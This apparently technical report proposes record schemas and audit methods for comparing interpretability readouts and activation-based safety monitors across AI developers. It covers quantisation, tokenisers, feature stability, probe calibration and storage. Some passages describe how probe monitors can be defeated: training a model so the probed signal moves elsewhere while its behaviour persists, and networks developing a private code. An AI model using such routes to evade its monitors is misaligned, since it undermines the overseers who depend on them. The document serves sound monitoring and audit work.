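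Pape and colleagues also found that machine learning papers rarely report the engine. An auditor would need its version too, because these tools contain mistakes. Lin reports that comparing interp-engine with other interpretability tools exposed several incorrect outputs from the others. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) warns that exporting a model to the GGUF format may also alter the numbers slightly, although the original and exported files both use 16-bit precision.

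### Quantised models

Developers often quantise a model before they deploy it, storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory. In the simplest method, the largest weight in a group sets the step size, and every other weight is rounded to the nearest multiple of that step. If the largest weight is 0.7, a 4-bit format has steps of 0.1, so a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.2. An 8-bit format has steps of about 0.0055, so the same weight becomes about 0.2315.

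*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) tested how quantisation affects readouts. Duan fed an unchanged sparse autoencoder, made for the full-precision Gemma-2-2B, activations from quantised copies of the model on the same 500,000 tokens. A feature (a direction the autoencoder has learned) counted as surviving if its values correlated at more than 0.9 with those from the full-precision model.

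| Bits per weight | Features that survived | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% | +46.1% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. At 7 bits, the model's predictions improved while almost a fifth of the features fell below the cut-off. A developer who checked only the predictions would have had no reason to suspect a problem with the logged features.

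The survival figures depend on the cut-off. At 6 bits, the features that failed still had correlations between 0.5 and 0.9, so they were degraded rather than lost. Duan also used the simplest rounding method, and more careful methods produce smaller errors.

In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) studied several models at 4 and 8 bits and, more reassuringly, saw no drastic change. For example, the number of neurons that stay close to zero on every text remained about the same. The two results are compatible, since the number of inactive neurons can stay the same while the values of the active ones shift. Quantisation probably changes a log of such totals less than a log of individual features, and 8-bit quantisation seems fairly safe for both.

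### Which text token 57 refers to

Each model family has its own tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, so position 57 in two models usually falls on different pieces of text. Suppose two tokenisers split the sentence "Delete the backups" as follows (an invented example, counting from zero):

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Delete | the | backups | | |
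| Model B | Del | ete | the | back | ups |

Comparing "token 2" would mean comparing A's vector for "backups" with B's vector for "the". Some programs also insert an invisible token at the start, which shifts every position by one, and chat systems add markers around each message.

Recording where each token begins and ends in the text solves the matching problem. "Backups" runs from character 11 to 18 in both models, so an auditor can match A's token 2 with B's tokens 3 and 4. But B still has two vectors for the word, and A has one. The auditor could use B's second vector, which the model computed after reading the whole word, or the average of the two, and the schema would have to specify which.

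Tokenisers also affect scores that average over tokens, such as the score from Kramár and colleagues' simplest probe design. If one tokeniser splits the harmful part of a conversation into twice as many tokens as another does, that part gets more weight in the average.

### What metadata can fix

Metadata is information about how a measurement was made, such as the software version or number format. Recording it helps in different ways depending on why two values differ.

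| Cause | What an auditor can do with the metadata | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Centring or folding | convert raw values into processed ones | no way back from centred values, since (4, 2, 3) also becomes (1, −1, 0) |
| Deliberate rotation or reordering | undo it, given the matrix | rounding errors |
| Precision, batch, engine or hardware | ask for a new run with matching settings | small differences if the settings can't match exactly |
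| Quantisation | see which version of the weights produced the values | readouts need new error rates for the quantised model |
| Tokeniser | match passages of text | different numbers of vectors for the same passage |
| Separate training | see that the models are unrelated | no common axes |

Centring loses information, so a standard should ask for raw values and let auditors process them afterwards. For most of the other rows, auditors can use metadata either to convert the values or to see what to hold constant in a new run.

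Separate training is different because two models trained from scratch compute different functions. There may be no exact rotation or reordering that turns one into the other, and if there isn't, nothing in the record can supply one. Sweeney looked for matching entries in Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, two generations from the same company, and accepted a pair only if it matched on three different kinds of text. Of 896 entries, 28 passed. In two other pairs of separately trained models, 10 of 2,048 and 15 of 1,536 passed.

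A full entry-by-entry map between the 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 predicted new activations worse than guessing each entry's average. Maps that mix many entries did better, but they don't match an individual entry, such as entry 212, to one in the other model.

Models with a common ancestor are a partial exception. Sweeney found that 96% of entries kept their place and sign between the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B and its maths version, and that all of them did between base models and their chat versions. An auditor could therefore compare successive versions of one developer's model entry by entry, or two companies' models if both started from the same open weights.

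Even when two models share axes, a readout from one may not work on the other. When Sweeney applied a sparse autoencoder from the base model to the maths version, the autoencoder reconstructed the activations with a normalised error of 0.67, where 0 would be perfect.

### An example record

The table below shows what a record for one logged activation might contain. All values are invented, and the record is not part of any existing standard. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file or text, and it changes if the contents change.

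| Field | Type | Example | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| `schema_version` | text | 0.1 | reading a field by an outdated definition |
| `weights_hash` | text | 9f3c… | treating two files as the same model because they share a name |
| `base_model` | text | none | comparing entries of unrelated models |
| `hook_point` | text | `resid_post`, layer 20 | comparing different places in the model |
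| `software` | list of names and versions | model code, adapter, engine | missing a silent change or a known bug |
| `weight_processing` | list of steps | empty | comparing centred values with raw ones |
| `basis` | "native" or the hash of a matrix | native | comparing rotated axes with original ones |
| `weight_format` | text | BF16, not quantised | using a probe on a quantised model it was not tested on |
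| `compute_format` | text | BF16 | mistaking rounding for a difference between models |
| `hardware` | text | 2 GPUs, with their type | repeating the run on a different set-up without noticing |
| `batch_size` | whole number | 8 | overlooking effects of texts processed together |
| `phase` | "prompt" or "generation" | generation | mixing values from different algorithms |
| `repeatability` | number | 0.013 | reading meaning into differences smaller than the noise |
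| `tokenizer_hash` | text | 41ab… | assuming that both models divide the text in the same way |
| `input_hash` | text | c07e… | comparing runs on different text, including hidden markers |
| `token_index` | whole number | 57 | losing track of which vector this is |
| `text_span` | two whole numbers | 231, 238 | matching token 57 with a different piece of text |
| `axes` | list of names and lengths | width: 4,096 | misreading the order or shape of the array |
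| `values` | FP32 numbers | 0.41, −1.73, … | rounding the numbers a second time when storing them |

Most of these fields stay the same throughout a run, so a developer could store them once and link thousands of activations to them. `batch_size` is harder to fill in on a busy server, where texts constantly join and leave the batch, and it doesn't record how long the other texts were. The `repeatability` field is a practical substitute. To fill it in, the developer runs a few texts under several batch sizes and records the typical gap relative to the vector's length, as Du and colleagues did. This figure shows only how far the value moves between runs, unlike the accuracy requirement for a flight recorder.

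A program could use the record to decide which comparisons to allow. If only `weight_processing` differs, it can convert the raw values before comparing them. If `compute_format` differs, it can ignore differences smaller than the recorded noise. If `base_model` is "none" for two separately trained models, it should not compare their `values` entry by entry, even if every setting in the two records is the same.

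## Comparing findings instead of raw activations

Separately trained models have no common axes, so an auditor can't learn much by comparing their activation vectors directly. Comparing readouts is more promising. Two developers could both report that a feature was active, that a certain mechanism produced an answer, that an activation translates into certain words, or that a probe gave a certain score. These readouts have names that people understand, so they at least seem as if they could mean the same thing in both systems.

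At a minimum, two people who examine the same system should get the same readout. Researchers have tested this for features and for mechanisms, and the results don't reliably match for either.

### Whether two autoencoders find the same features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates an activation vector h as

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

where d₁, d₂ and so on are learned directions, z₁, z₂ and so on show how strongly each feature is active, and b is a fixed offset. The encoder computes the z values and the decoder stores the directions. An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, but few of them are active for any one token. If every SAE found the same features, a schema could list them and developers could log their values, much as physicists log reconstructed particles.

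Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They then paired the 32,768 features of one SAE with those of the other to maximise the average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles). They did this once with the encoder's vectors and once with the decoder's. They called a feature shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees.

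Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds on the small model, about 35% of an SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight SAEs. Many of these unmatched features had sensible descriptions. For example, one responded to abbreviated names of places and institutions in legal citations, while its nearest partner in the other SAE responded to punctuation marks. A developer could therefore log a readable feature that a second training run would not find.

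Later work looks more encouraging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared, using a similar cut-off for the decoder's vectors alone. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. Removing the stable features damaged the SAE's reconstructions and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments.

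Unstable features still carry some information. Suppose one run learns three features that point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees in a plane, and another run learns three that point at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The nearest pairs are 60 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.5, which is too low to count as a match. Yet both sets can describe every point in the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found something like this in real SAEs, where the unstable features of different runs occupied much the same region of activation space. An auditor might therefore be able to compare the total activity in such a region even when the individual features don't match.

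The stability of features also depends on the type of SAE. The SAEs above keep a fixed number of the largest z values and set the rest to zero. An older type, which penalises large values, had 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones, but it captured 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the main type. A standards body that wanted reproducible features would have to decide how much accuracy to give up.

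More training data also helps, but SAEs that reconstruct activations well may not have reproducible features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as a reference SAE trained on 500 million. But for one type of SAE, only 2% of the features matched the reference by the strict criterion, rising to 29% with 50 million tokens. Loosely matched features could have unrelated meanings. In one pair, the feature from the small SAE responded to medical words, and its match responded to mathematical expressions and code.

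Findings can also differ because SAEs have different dictionary sizes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAE features are canonical, meaning unique, complete and indivisible. To test completeness, they added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones. This often improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete. In one SAE, 657 of the 1,536 features, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in an SAE half the size.

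To test whether SAE features can be divided further, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts such as science, fame and Germany. A language model given only the descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

They also explain how large SAEs come to combine concepts. A small SAE might describe coloured shapes with three colour features and three shape features. A larger one might have nine features, one for each combination, because "blue square" then takes one active feature instead of two. If two developers log how often "blue" is active, the one with the larger SAE could report almost no blue shapes, even if their models are identical.

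A schema can therefore use SAE features only if it identifies the exact SAE as well as the feature number. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from features that had reappeared across many runs and lost little accuracy, which suggests a way to choose better features. Auditors could use such an SAE for successive versions of the same model, but they would need to retest it after each change because quantisation and further training can badly damage SAE readouts.

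### Whether a mechanism has one explanation

A developer might log a mechanism instead of a feature, for example "these five attention heads find the name and copy it to the output". Researchers call the set of parts responsible for a behaviour a circuit. Two developers' circuits are worth comparing only if each network has one correct circuit for the behaviour, or if an auditor can recognise when different circuits are equivalent.

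Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. Even on paper there are several ways to do this:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The network had six hidden neurons and contained 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on its own. On average, logical operations could be assigned to a circuit's neurons in about 536 ways that fitted all the data, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer explanations, probably because they had less spare capacity.

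These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that one could be pragmatic and ask only that an explanation predict behaviour or help people change it. That may be enough for an engineer fixing a fault. An auditor comparing two developers has a harder problem, because one developer might report the first formula and the other the second, even though their networks are identical.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much this could affect a regulatory filing. Mahale studied how GPT-2 small works out which of two people in a sentence receives something, running one library of circuit-finding tools with thousands of combinations of settings, all from published implementations. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement, such as "early layers, distributed", meant for the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires. Two randomly chosen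 combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) located the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common (28%) located it in the late layers.

A schema could reduce the disagreement by fixing the settings, but probably not by enough:

| What everyone agrees on | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|
| nothing | 73% |
| the metric for judging a circuit, the most influential setting | 59% |
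| circuit size, with statements that mention only early, middle or late layers | 27% |

These figures come from a single-author preprint about one model and one task. More than half of the settings produced no circuit, and one metric accounts for about half of those that did. Circuits of the same size agreed more often than random ones, so the circuits did contain information. Some of the instability may be noise that better methods could remove. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) notes that unstable circuits are consistent with there being no unique answer but don't prove it.

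A more fundamental objection is that circuits with different parts may do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models copying sequences of words. Circuits found with rare words looked different from those found with common words. But the connections specific to one group also worked for the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests were capable of finding differences, since they detected one in small transformers that used two different rules.

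Mahale anticipated this objection and found almost no correlation between which examples his different circuits got right. This is less damaging than it sounds, because at some sizes the circuits were right only about half the time and so hardly explained the behaviour. At the sizes where they were right about 95% of the time, they agreed on 92% of the examples, and the low correlation means only that they made their rare mistakes mostly on different examples.

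So auditors shouldn't conclude from two different circuit diagrams that two systems work differently. A more useful record would contain a tested prediction, such as "switching off these heads lowers accuracy from 95% to 50%". Mahale also proposes that developers list the settings a competent analyst could defend and report how many lead to the same statement. This share would be a good schema field, although a developer could inflate it by listing only settings that agree.

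### Methods that relate two models

Sawant and Krejčí describe a "universality hypothesis" that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar circuits. If it holds, researchers may be able to translate between two models even if the models have no common axes. All of the following methods start by running the same texts through both models.

| Method | What it needs | What it provides |
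|---|---|---|
| Similarity measure | activations from both models | a number for how alike the models are |
| Learned map | the same, plus new texts to test the map | a translation of one model's vectors into the other's |
| Crosscoder | activations from both models during its training | features with one value and a direction in each model |
| Shared feature dictionary | an agreed list of features and an encoder for each model | the same feature fields for every developer |

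A similarity measure can compare two models by how each one relates the same texts to each other. Suppose that in both models, the vectors for two texts about hacking have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.1 with the vector for a recipe. The models then look alike on these three texts, even if one uses vectors of 2,048 entries and the other 4,096. Rotating all of either model's vectors together doesn't change the result. But an auditor can't use the measure to work out what a particular probe score in one model corresponds to in the other.

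A learned map can do this in principle. If M and c are fitted so that

x_A ≈ M x_B + c

then a probe with weights w for model A also gives a probe for model B, because

w · x_A ≈ (Mᵀw) · x_B + w · c

For example, suppose M turns B's vector (p, q) into (2q, p), c is zero, and A's probe has weights (1, 0.5). The translated probe then has weights (0.5, 2). If B's vector is (2, 1), its translation is (2, 2). A's probe applied to the translation gives 3, as does the translated probe applied to B's original vector.

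A map can be accurate on average and still lose the property the probe detects. If that property accounts for 1% of the variation in A's activations, a map could capture 95% of the variation and miss the property completely. An auditor should therefore test a translated probe on labelled cases and not rely on the map's average error.

"Model stitching" is another test of a map. Researchers feed the translated activations into the second model's later layers, which finish the computation. According to Leask and colleagues, a small loss of performance suggests that the models' internal representations are closely aligned. This loss is also an average, so stitching could work well for ordinary text but badly for the rare conversations an auditor cares about.

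A crosscoder is an SAE that learns from two models at once. It uses the same z values for both but gives each feature two directions:

h_A ≈ z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + b_A

h_B ≈ z₁b₁ + z₂b₂ + … + b_B

If b₁ is close to zero, the first feature plays little role in model B. A crosscoder suits comparisons between a base model and its chat version, but two competing companies would have to pool their activations or send them to a third party to use one. Since a crosscoder is a kind of SAE, an auditor should also check whether training it with a different random seed produces the same features.

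A shared dictionary would go further by fixing the features in advance and fitting an encoder for every new model. Somebody would have to maintain the list and decide when to add features. If a model represented something new, the dictionary would have no field for it, which is a drawback if the auditor is looking for unexpected behaviour.

Some evidence suggests that models have enough in common for such methods to work. Ghosh and colleagues cite research that found similar spaces spanned by SAE features in different language models, and Gerasimov and colleagues cite work that identified corresponding features in different architectures. This similarity doesn't guarantee that a readout will transfer from one model to another. Sweeney's SAE, for example, transferred poorly even between a base model and its maths version. None of these studies transferred a working safety monitor from one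 company's model to another's.

Developers can avoid translation by following the same procedure in each model. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reports a draft replication of Anthropic's research on emotion concepts in six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The replication is by Zach Goldfine, who built a tool that repeats a published experiment in different models and encourages a standard format for the results. Developers could similarly each train a probe on the same labelled examples. The probes' weights would not be comparable, but an auditor could compare how well the probes work.

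### Readouts in words

Verbal readouts seem to avoid the need for a map, because people can read them whichever model they come from. However, the words may not be accurate.

For SAE features, a language model usually looks at texts that activate a feature and writes a description. A model then uses the description to predict which unseen texts will activate the feature. In Paulo and Belrose's study, the descriptions averaged 0.72 on this test, on a scale from 0 to 1. The test catches wrong descriptions, but a high score doesn't show that the feature represents anything the model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, and some of the descriptions still scored highly. Even in an untrained model, a feature can respond consistently to a certain word fragment.

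Developers can also raise these scores without understanding the model better. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on randomly chosen activations with SAEs trained on activations chosen to be as varied as possible. The varied activations improved description scores in 79% of comparisons but generally made reconstructions worse. If an auditor ranked two developers by description score, the ranking might reflect how they chose their SAE training data.

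Another approach, the logit lens, converts an activation into a ranking of tokens from the model's own vocabulary. It takes a residual stream vector from a middle layer and applies the steps that normally turn the final vector into logits. If "malware" and "exploit" rank near the top while the model is still processing an innocent-looking request, the auditor has a useful lead. The absence of such words is weaker evidence, because the middle layers may store information in a form that only later layers turn into words. Scores and ranks are also hard to compare across models with different vocabularies, since fifth place among 50,000 tokens isn't the same as fifth among 200,000.

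A natural language autoencoder uses a written description where an SAE uses z values. One network describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from those words alone. Developers can measure how good the reconstruction is, and a vague description should lead to a poor one. But the two networks could develop a private code, in which an odd choice of adjective carries information that no human reader would notice. An auditor could check for this by paraphrasing the description and seeing whether the reconstruction gets much worse.

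Neither a good prediction nor a good reconstruction shows that the model uses the information. To test that, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the description implies. If the description is "the user is a child", removing that information from the activation should make the answer less suited to a child.

The most practical way to compare systems from different developers is to turn each verbal readout into a yes-or-no result. An auditor could run labelled conversations through both systems and count how often each system's readouts mention a cyber-attack, both when the conversation contains one and when it doesn't. The same calibration works for SAE features and probe scores, and it doesn't require the models' internals to correspond.

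### A worked audit of two developers

Suppose the two developers' monitors, which each fired on 1.6% of conversations, are both probes that detect requests for help with a cyber-attack. All the numbers below are invented. The auditor gives both developers the same test set of 1,000 harmless conversations and 200 that contain such a request. Each developer runs the set through its own chatbot and probe.

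| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms at a threshold of 0.7 | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 2 of 1,000 (0.2%) |
| Requests caught at a threshold of 0.7 | 160 of 200 (80%) | 110 of 200 (55%) |
| Threshold that gives 1% false alarms | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Requests caught at that threshold | 120 of 200 (60%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |

At a threshold of 0.7, the probes look very different, mostly because that threshold is lenient for A and strict for B. When each probe's threshold is set so that both raise false alarms at the same rate, B catches 5 percentage points more than A.

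The 95% margin of error on that gap is about 9.5 points if the two results are independent, so this test doesn't show that B is better. The results for individual conversations could change this conclusion. If A caught 20 requests that B missed, and B caught 30 that A missed, the gap could easily be luck. If B caught everything that A caught plus ten more, a split that one-sided would happen by luck only about 1 time in 500. The totals are the same in both cases, so the auditor needs the result for each conversation.

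Now suppose each developer applies its new threshold to 10,000 real conversations, and both probes flag 160, or 1.6%. Some of these are false alarms, and the probes also miss some requests. If π is the true share of conversations with a request, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the flag rate q is

q = πd + (1 − π)f

Solving for π gives

π = (q − f) / (d − f)

For A this is (1.6 − 1) / (60 − 1), or about 1.0%, and for B it is (1.6 − 1) / (65 − 1), or about 0.9%. So the two systems seem to receive about the same share of cyber-attack requests.

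The estimates are fragile, however, because most of the flagged conversations are false alarms. If A's true false-alarm rate were 0.5%, its estimated share would rise to about 1.8%. At 1.5%, it would fall to about 0.2%. Even if the false-alarm rate is the same in the test and in real use, 10 false alarms in 1,000 conversations are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%. At 1.8%, the formula gives a negative share. The two records are therefore consistent with equal shares, but also with one share being several times the other.

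Uncertainty in the detection rate matters much less. If A's true detection rate were 53% or 67%, the estimate would be about 1.2% or 0.9%. The auditor should therefore add harmless conversations, which are also easier to collect, before adding more requests. With 100,000 harmless conversations and 1,000 false alarms, the uncertainty in the false-alarm rate would leave A's estimate between roughly 0.9% and 1.1%.

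The formula can also reveal a bad calibration. Suppose A had flagged 1.6% of real conversations at its old threshold of 0.7, where its false-alarm rate in the test was 5%. The estimated share would be (1.6 − 5) / (80 − 5), or −4.5%, which is impossible. The auditor would then know that the harmless conversations in the test triggered the probe more often than real ones do.

### What a readout record needs

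The fields in this example record are based on the problems above. The record would link to the activation record described earlier, which already covers the model version, layer and software.

| Field | Example | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| `property` | a written definition with borderline cases | developers may disagree about what counts as a cyber-attack |
| `readout_hash` | 7be1… | a retrained probe or SAE is a different instrument |
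| `unit` | conversation | false alarms add up over the messages in a conversation |
| `rule` | average over tokens, threshold 0.88 | the same score can lead to different results |
| `test_set` | name and version | error rates apply only to the cases tested |
| `test_counts` | 10 of 1,000; 120 of 200 | percentages alone don't show the margin of error |
| `test_results` | one line per case | totals hide whether the probes catch the same cases |
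| `sample` | 10,000 conversations, chosen at random in one week | filtered or older samples may differ |
| `flagged` and `confirmed` | 160 and 60 | a check on the false-alarm rate in real use |
| `rerun_agreement` | 0.9 | features and circuits can change with the seed or settings |
| `used_in_training` | no | training can spoil a readout |

The `unit` field can change the result a great deal. If a probe raises false alarms on 1% of messages, and the false alarms are independent, it will raise at least one in about 18% of 20-message conversations. Two developers could both report "1% false alarms", one per message and the other per conversation, even though their probes create very different amounts of work for reviewers.

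The record leaves out the share of flagged test conversations that contained a request, because that share doesn't carry over to real use. At its new threshold, A flagged 130 test conversations, and 120 of them (92%) contained a request. In the real sample, if 1% of all conversations contain a request, only about 60 of the 160 flagged conversations do (38%). The share is lower for the same probe because requests are much rarer in real use.

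### When test cases differ from real use

The most obvious objection to this scheme is that shared test cases may not represent what either system encounters. Strong evidence supports this objection, since both the WildChat monitors and Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection probes did worse on new material. If the false-alarm rate doubled to 2%, the estimates in the worked audit would be meaningless.

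Developers also have different users. If A's customers are mostly programmers, their harmless conversations will contain more mentions of exploits and passwords, and A's probe may raise more false alarms than B's for that reason alone. A single test set would miss this difference, and a larger public one might not help, because it might only add more conversations unlike those each developer's users have.

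Reviewing some of the real conversations is a better remedy. If people read A's 160 flagged conversations and confirm 60 requests, the calibration from the test set looks about right. If they confirm only 20, the real false-alarm rate is closer to 1.4%, and the estimated share falls to about 0.3%. Checking for missed requests takes more work. At a true share of 1%, the 9,840 conversations that A didn't flag would contain about 40 requests, so reviewers would have to read roughly 250 conversations to find one.

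Shared test cases are useful even when they aren't representative, because they show how two probes perform on the same material. Reviewing separate conversations can't show this, but the auditor can use those conversations to estimate how common the property is in each system. The auditor should keep part of the test set secret so that developers can't tune their probes to it.

### When developers train against the readout

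A developer that regularly measures a probe score may be tempted to train the model to lower it. Suppose two entries of a model's residual stream each encode whether a request involves a cyber-attack, and the probe reads only the first. Training could push the first entry to zero while later layers keep using the second. The score would then fall without any change in the model's behaviour.

Metrics for explanations have a similar weakness. Mahale cites research in which Hsia and colleagues inflated two common scores for explanation quality without changing the predictions or the explanations.

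In the worked audit, training of this kind could look like an improvement. Suppose A's detection rate falls from 60% to 10%, while its false-alarm rate stays at 1% and requests still make up 1% of conversations. The probe now flags 1.09% of conversations. The formula gives the correct share of 1.0% if it uses the new detection rate, but the old rate would give about 0.2%, and requests would seem to have become much rarer. The test cases must therefore go through the system again after every round of training, even if the developer hasn't changed the probe.

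This works well for cyber-attack requests because people can label them by reading the text. It is harder for a property of the model itself, such as deception, because the auditor needs cases where the truth is known independently.

An auditor with access to activations can also train a new probe on the same labelled cases. If the new probe succeeds where the old one fails, the model still has the information but stores it differently. If both fail, training may have removed the information, or moved it to another layer or into a form that a simple probe can't read. Behavioural tests can help decide between these explanations. A developer that wants to use one probe in training should keep at least one other probe out of training, and preferably leave that one to the auditor.

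## Storing, checking and giving access to the record

An auditor who wants to try a new probe on last year's conversations needs the activations from those conversations. If the developer didn't store them at the time, someone has to recompute them from the text.

### How much space activations take

Take a model with 80 layers and a residual stream of width 8,192, stored at 2 bytes per number. One vector per layer for a single token takes up

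80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes

or about 1.31 MB. The table shows what this means for a million conversations of 1,000 tokens each, a billion tokens in total.

| What the developer stores | Bytes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| every layer, every token | 1.31 million per token | 1.31 PB (1.31 million GB) |
| one layer, every token | 16,384 per token | 16.4 TB |
| 20 probe scores for every token | 80 per token | 80 GB |
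| one layer, last token of each of a million responses | 16,384 per response | 16.4 GB |
| the text, as token numbers | 4 per token | 4 GB |

The one-layer figure is in line with practice. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes recording one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, for 3 billion tokens. The compressed files took up about 33 TB, or 11 kB per token.

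Attention patterns take up more space than the residual stream because they contain a weight for every pair of tokens. If each layer has 64 heads, the patterns for a 1,000-token conversation take about 5.1 GB, compared with 1.31 GB for the residual stream. At 10,000 tokens they take about 512 GB, compared with 13.1 GB. vLLM Hook, IBM's plug-in for the vLLM inference engine, avoids storing the patterns by saving a layer's query and key vectors and recalculating the patterns of selected heads afterwards (Ko, Fang and colleagues, *vLLM Hook v1*, 2026). The space these vectors take up grows in proportion to the length of the text, not its square.

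Developers also have to track which conversation each vector came from. Inference engines join the tokens of unrelated conversations into one long array. If three conversations have 40, 100 and 60 tokens, the array has 200 rows, and row 57 (counting from zero) is token 17 of the second conversation. The engine may also process a long prompt in several chunks. Goodfire therefore tags each piece with a sequence identifier, a token offset and a chunk number. Its engineers also had to account for the SGLang engine's `seq_lens` field, whose meaning changes depending on whether the model is processing a prompt or generating a response. A tracking mistake would file one customer's activations under another customer's conversation.

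### What recording costs while the model runs

A developer may reach the limit of the GPU's connection to the rest of the computer before running out of disk space. Activations start out in the GPU's memory, and the connection can carry only so much data per second. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents DMI-Lib, a tool that copies activations into a buffer on the GPU and moves them out in the background. This works well until the hook points produce data faster than the connection can carry it. In a test where the model only read prompts, a small set of hook points added 13% to 32% to the running time, while all 325 hook points, including attention patterns, added 575% to 726%.

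*vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026) reports a much lighter use of its plug-in, in which it reads a few attention heads to detect prompt injection (instructions hidden in a text to hijack the model). ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction* compares DMI-Lib with vLLM's built-in recording function. The next table adds vLLM-Lens and interp-engine.

| Tool and source | Model and set-up | What it recorded | Cost |
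|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM Hook, Ko and Chen | Granite 3.1 8B, hardware not stated | selected attention heads | 1.072 seconds instead of 1.060 (+1%) |
| vLLM Hook, Yu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B, one H100 GPU, one request per second | every layer | first token after 152–252 milliseconds instead of 12–34 |
| DMI-Lib, Yu and colleagues | same models, up to 16 requests per second | every layer | less than 10% more time per output token |
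| vLLM's own function, ProjectDMX | Qwen3-4B, one A100 GPU, no writing to disk | hidden states | 20–42% fewer prompt tokens per second |
| vLLM-Lens, its developers | OPT-30B, one GPU, 1,000 completions | one layer, every token | about 20% slower than plain vLLM |
| interp-engine, Lin | DeepSeek V4 Flash, hardware not stated | a readout called the Jacobian lens | about 7 times faster than Hugging Face's Transformers |

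The last row doesn't show how much slower the model runs than it would without recording, which is a developer's main question. The two rows for vLLM Hook probably don't contradict each other. Reading a few heads is a much smaller job than copying every layer, and the version Yu and colleagues tested made the model wait for each copy to finish. Ko and colleagues say version 1 has only a small overhead when the model generates text, but they give no measurements.

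All of these figures come from people with a stake in one of the tools, so a developer should repeat the test on its own system. The results suggest that recording one layer or a few heads is practical, but recording everything in a busy service is not. Recording only a response's last token adds even less overhead. According to IBM's *vLLM.hook* code page, the time this takes does not grow with the length of the prompt.

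Recording can also change what the model computes. Engines save time by merging several steps into one, and a hook point between two steps can prevent this and add an extra rounding step. Yu and colleagues found that hook points on queries and keys slightly changed the output of Qwen3-0.6B in the BF16 format, while most others left it bit-for-bit identical. The list of active hook points therefore belongs in the record's metadata, along with the number format.

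### Choosing what to keep

| Choice | Storage for the billion tokens above | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| record everything | 1.31 PB | cost, and a large store of sensitive data |
| random sample of 1 conversation in 1,000 | 1.31 TB | rare events are usually missing |
| record on a trigger that fires for 1% of conversations | 13.1 TB | cases that the trigger misses are missing from the log too |
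| keep readouts only | 80 GB for 20 scores per token | nobody can apply a new probe later |
| replay when needed | 4 GB of text, plus the weights | someone must still be able to run the old model |

A random sample is good for estimating how common something is, but bad for investigating a particular incident. If ten of a million conversations go seriously wrong, a sample of 1 in 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of containing any of the ten.

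A system that uses triggers, such as a payment or a probe alarm, saves data when trouble is more likely. But an auditor who sees only triggered records can't estimate how much the triggers miss, so a developer that uses them should also keep a small random sample. A trigger may also fire late. If an agent requests a payment at token 900, the vectors for the first 899 tokens are gone unless the system held them in a buffer or can recompute them.

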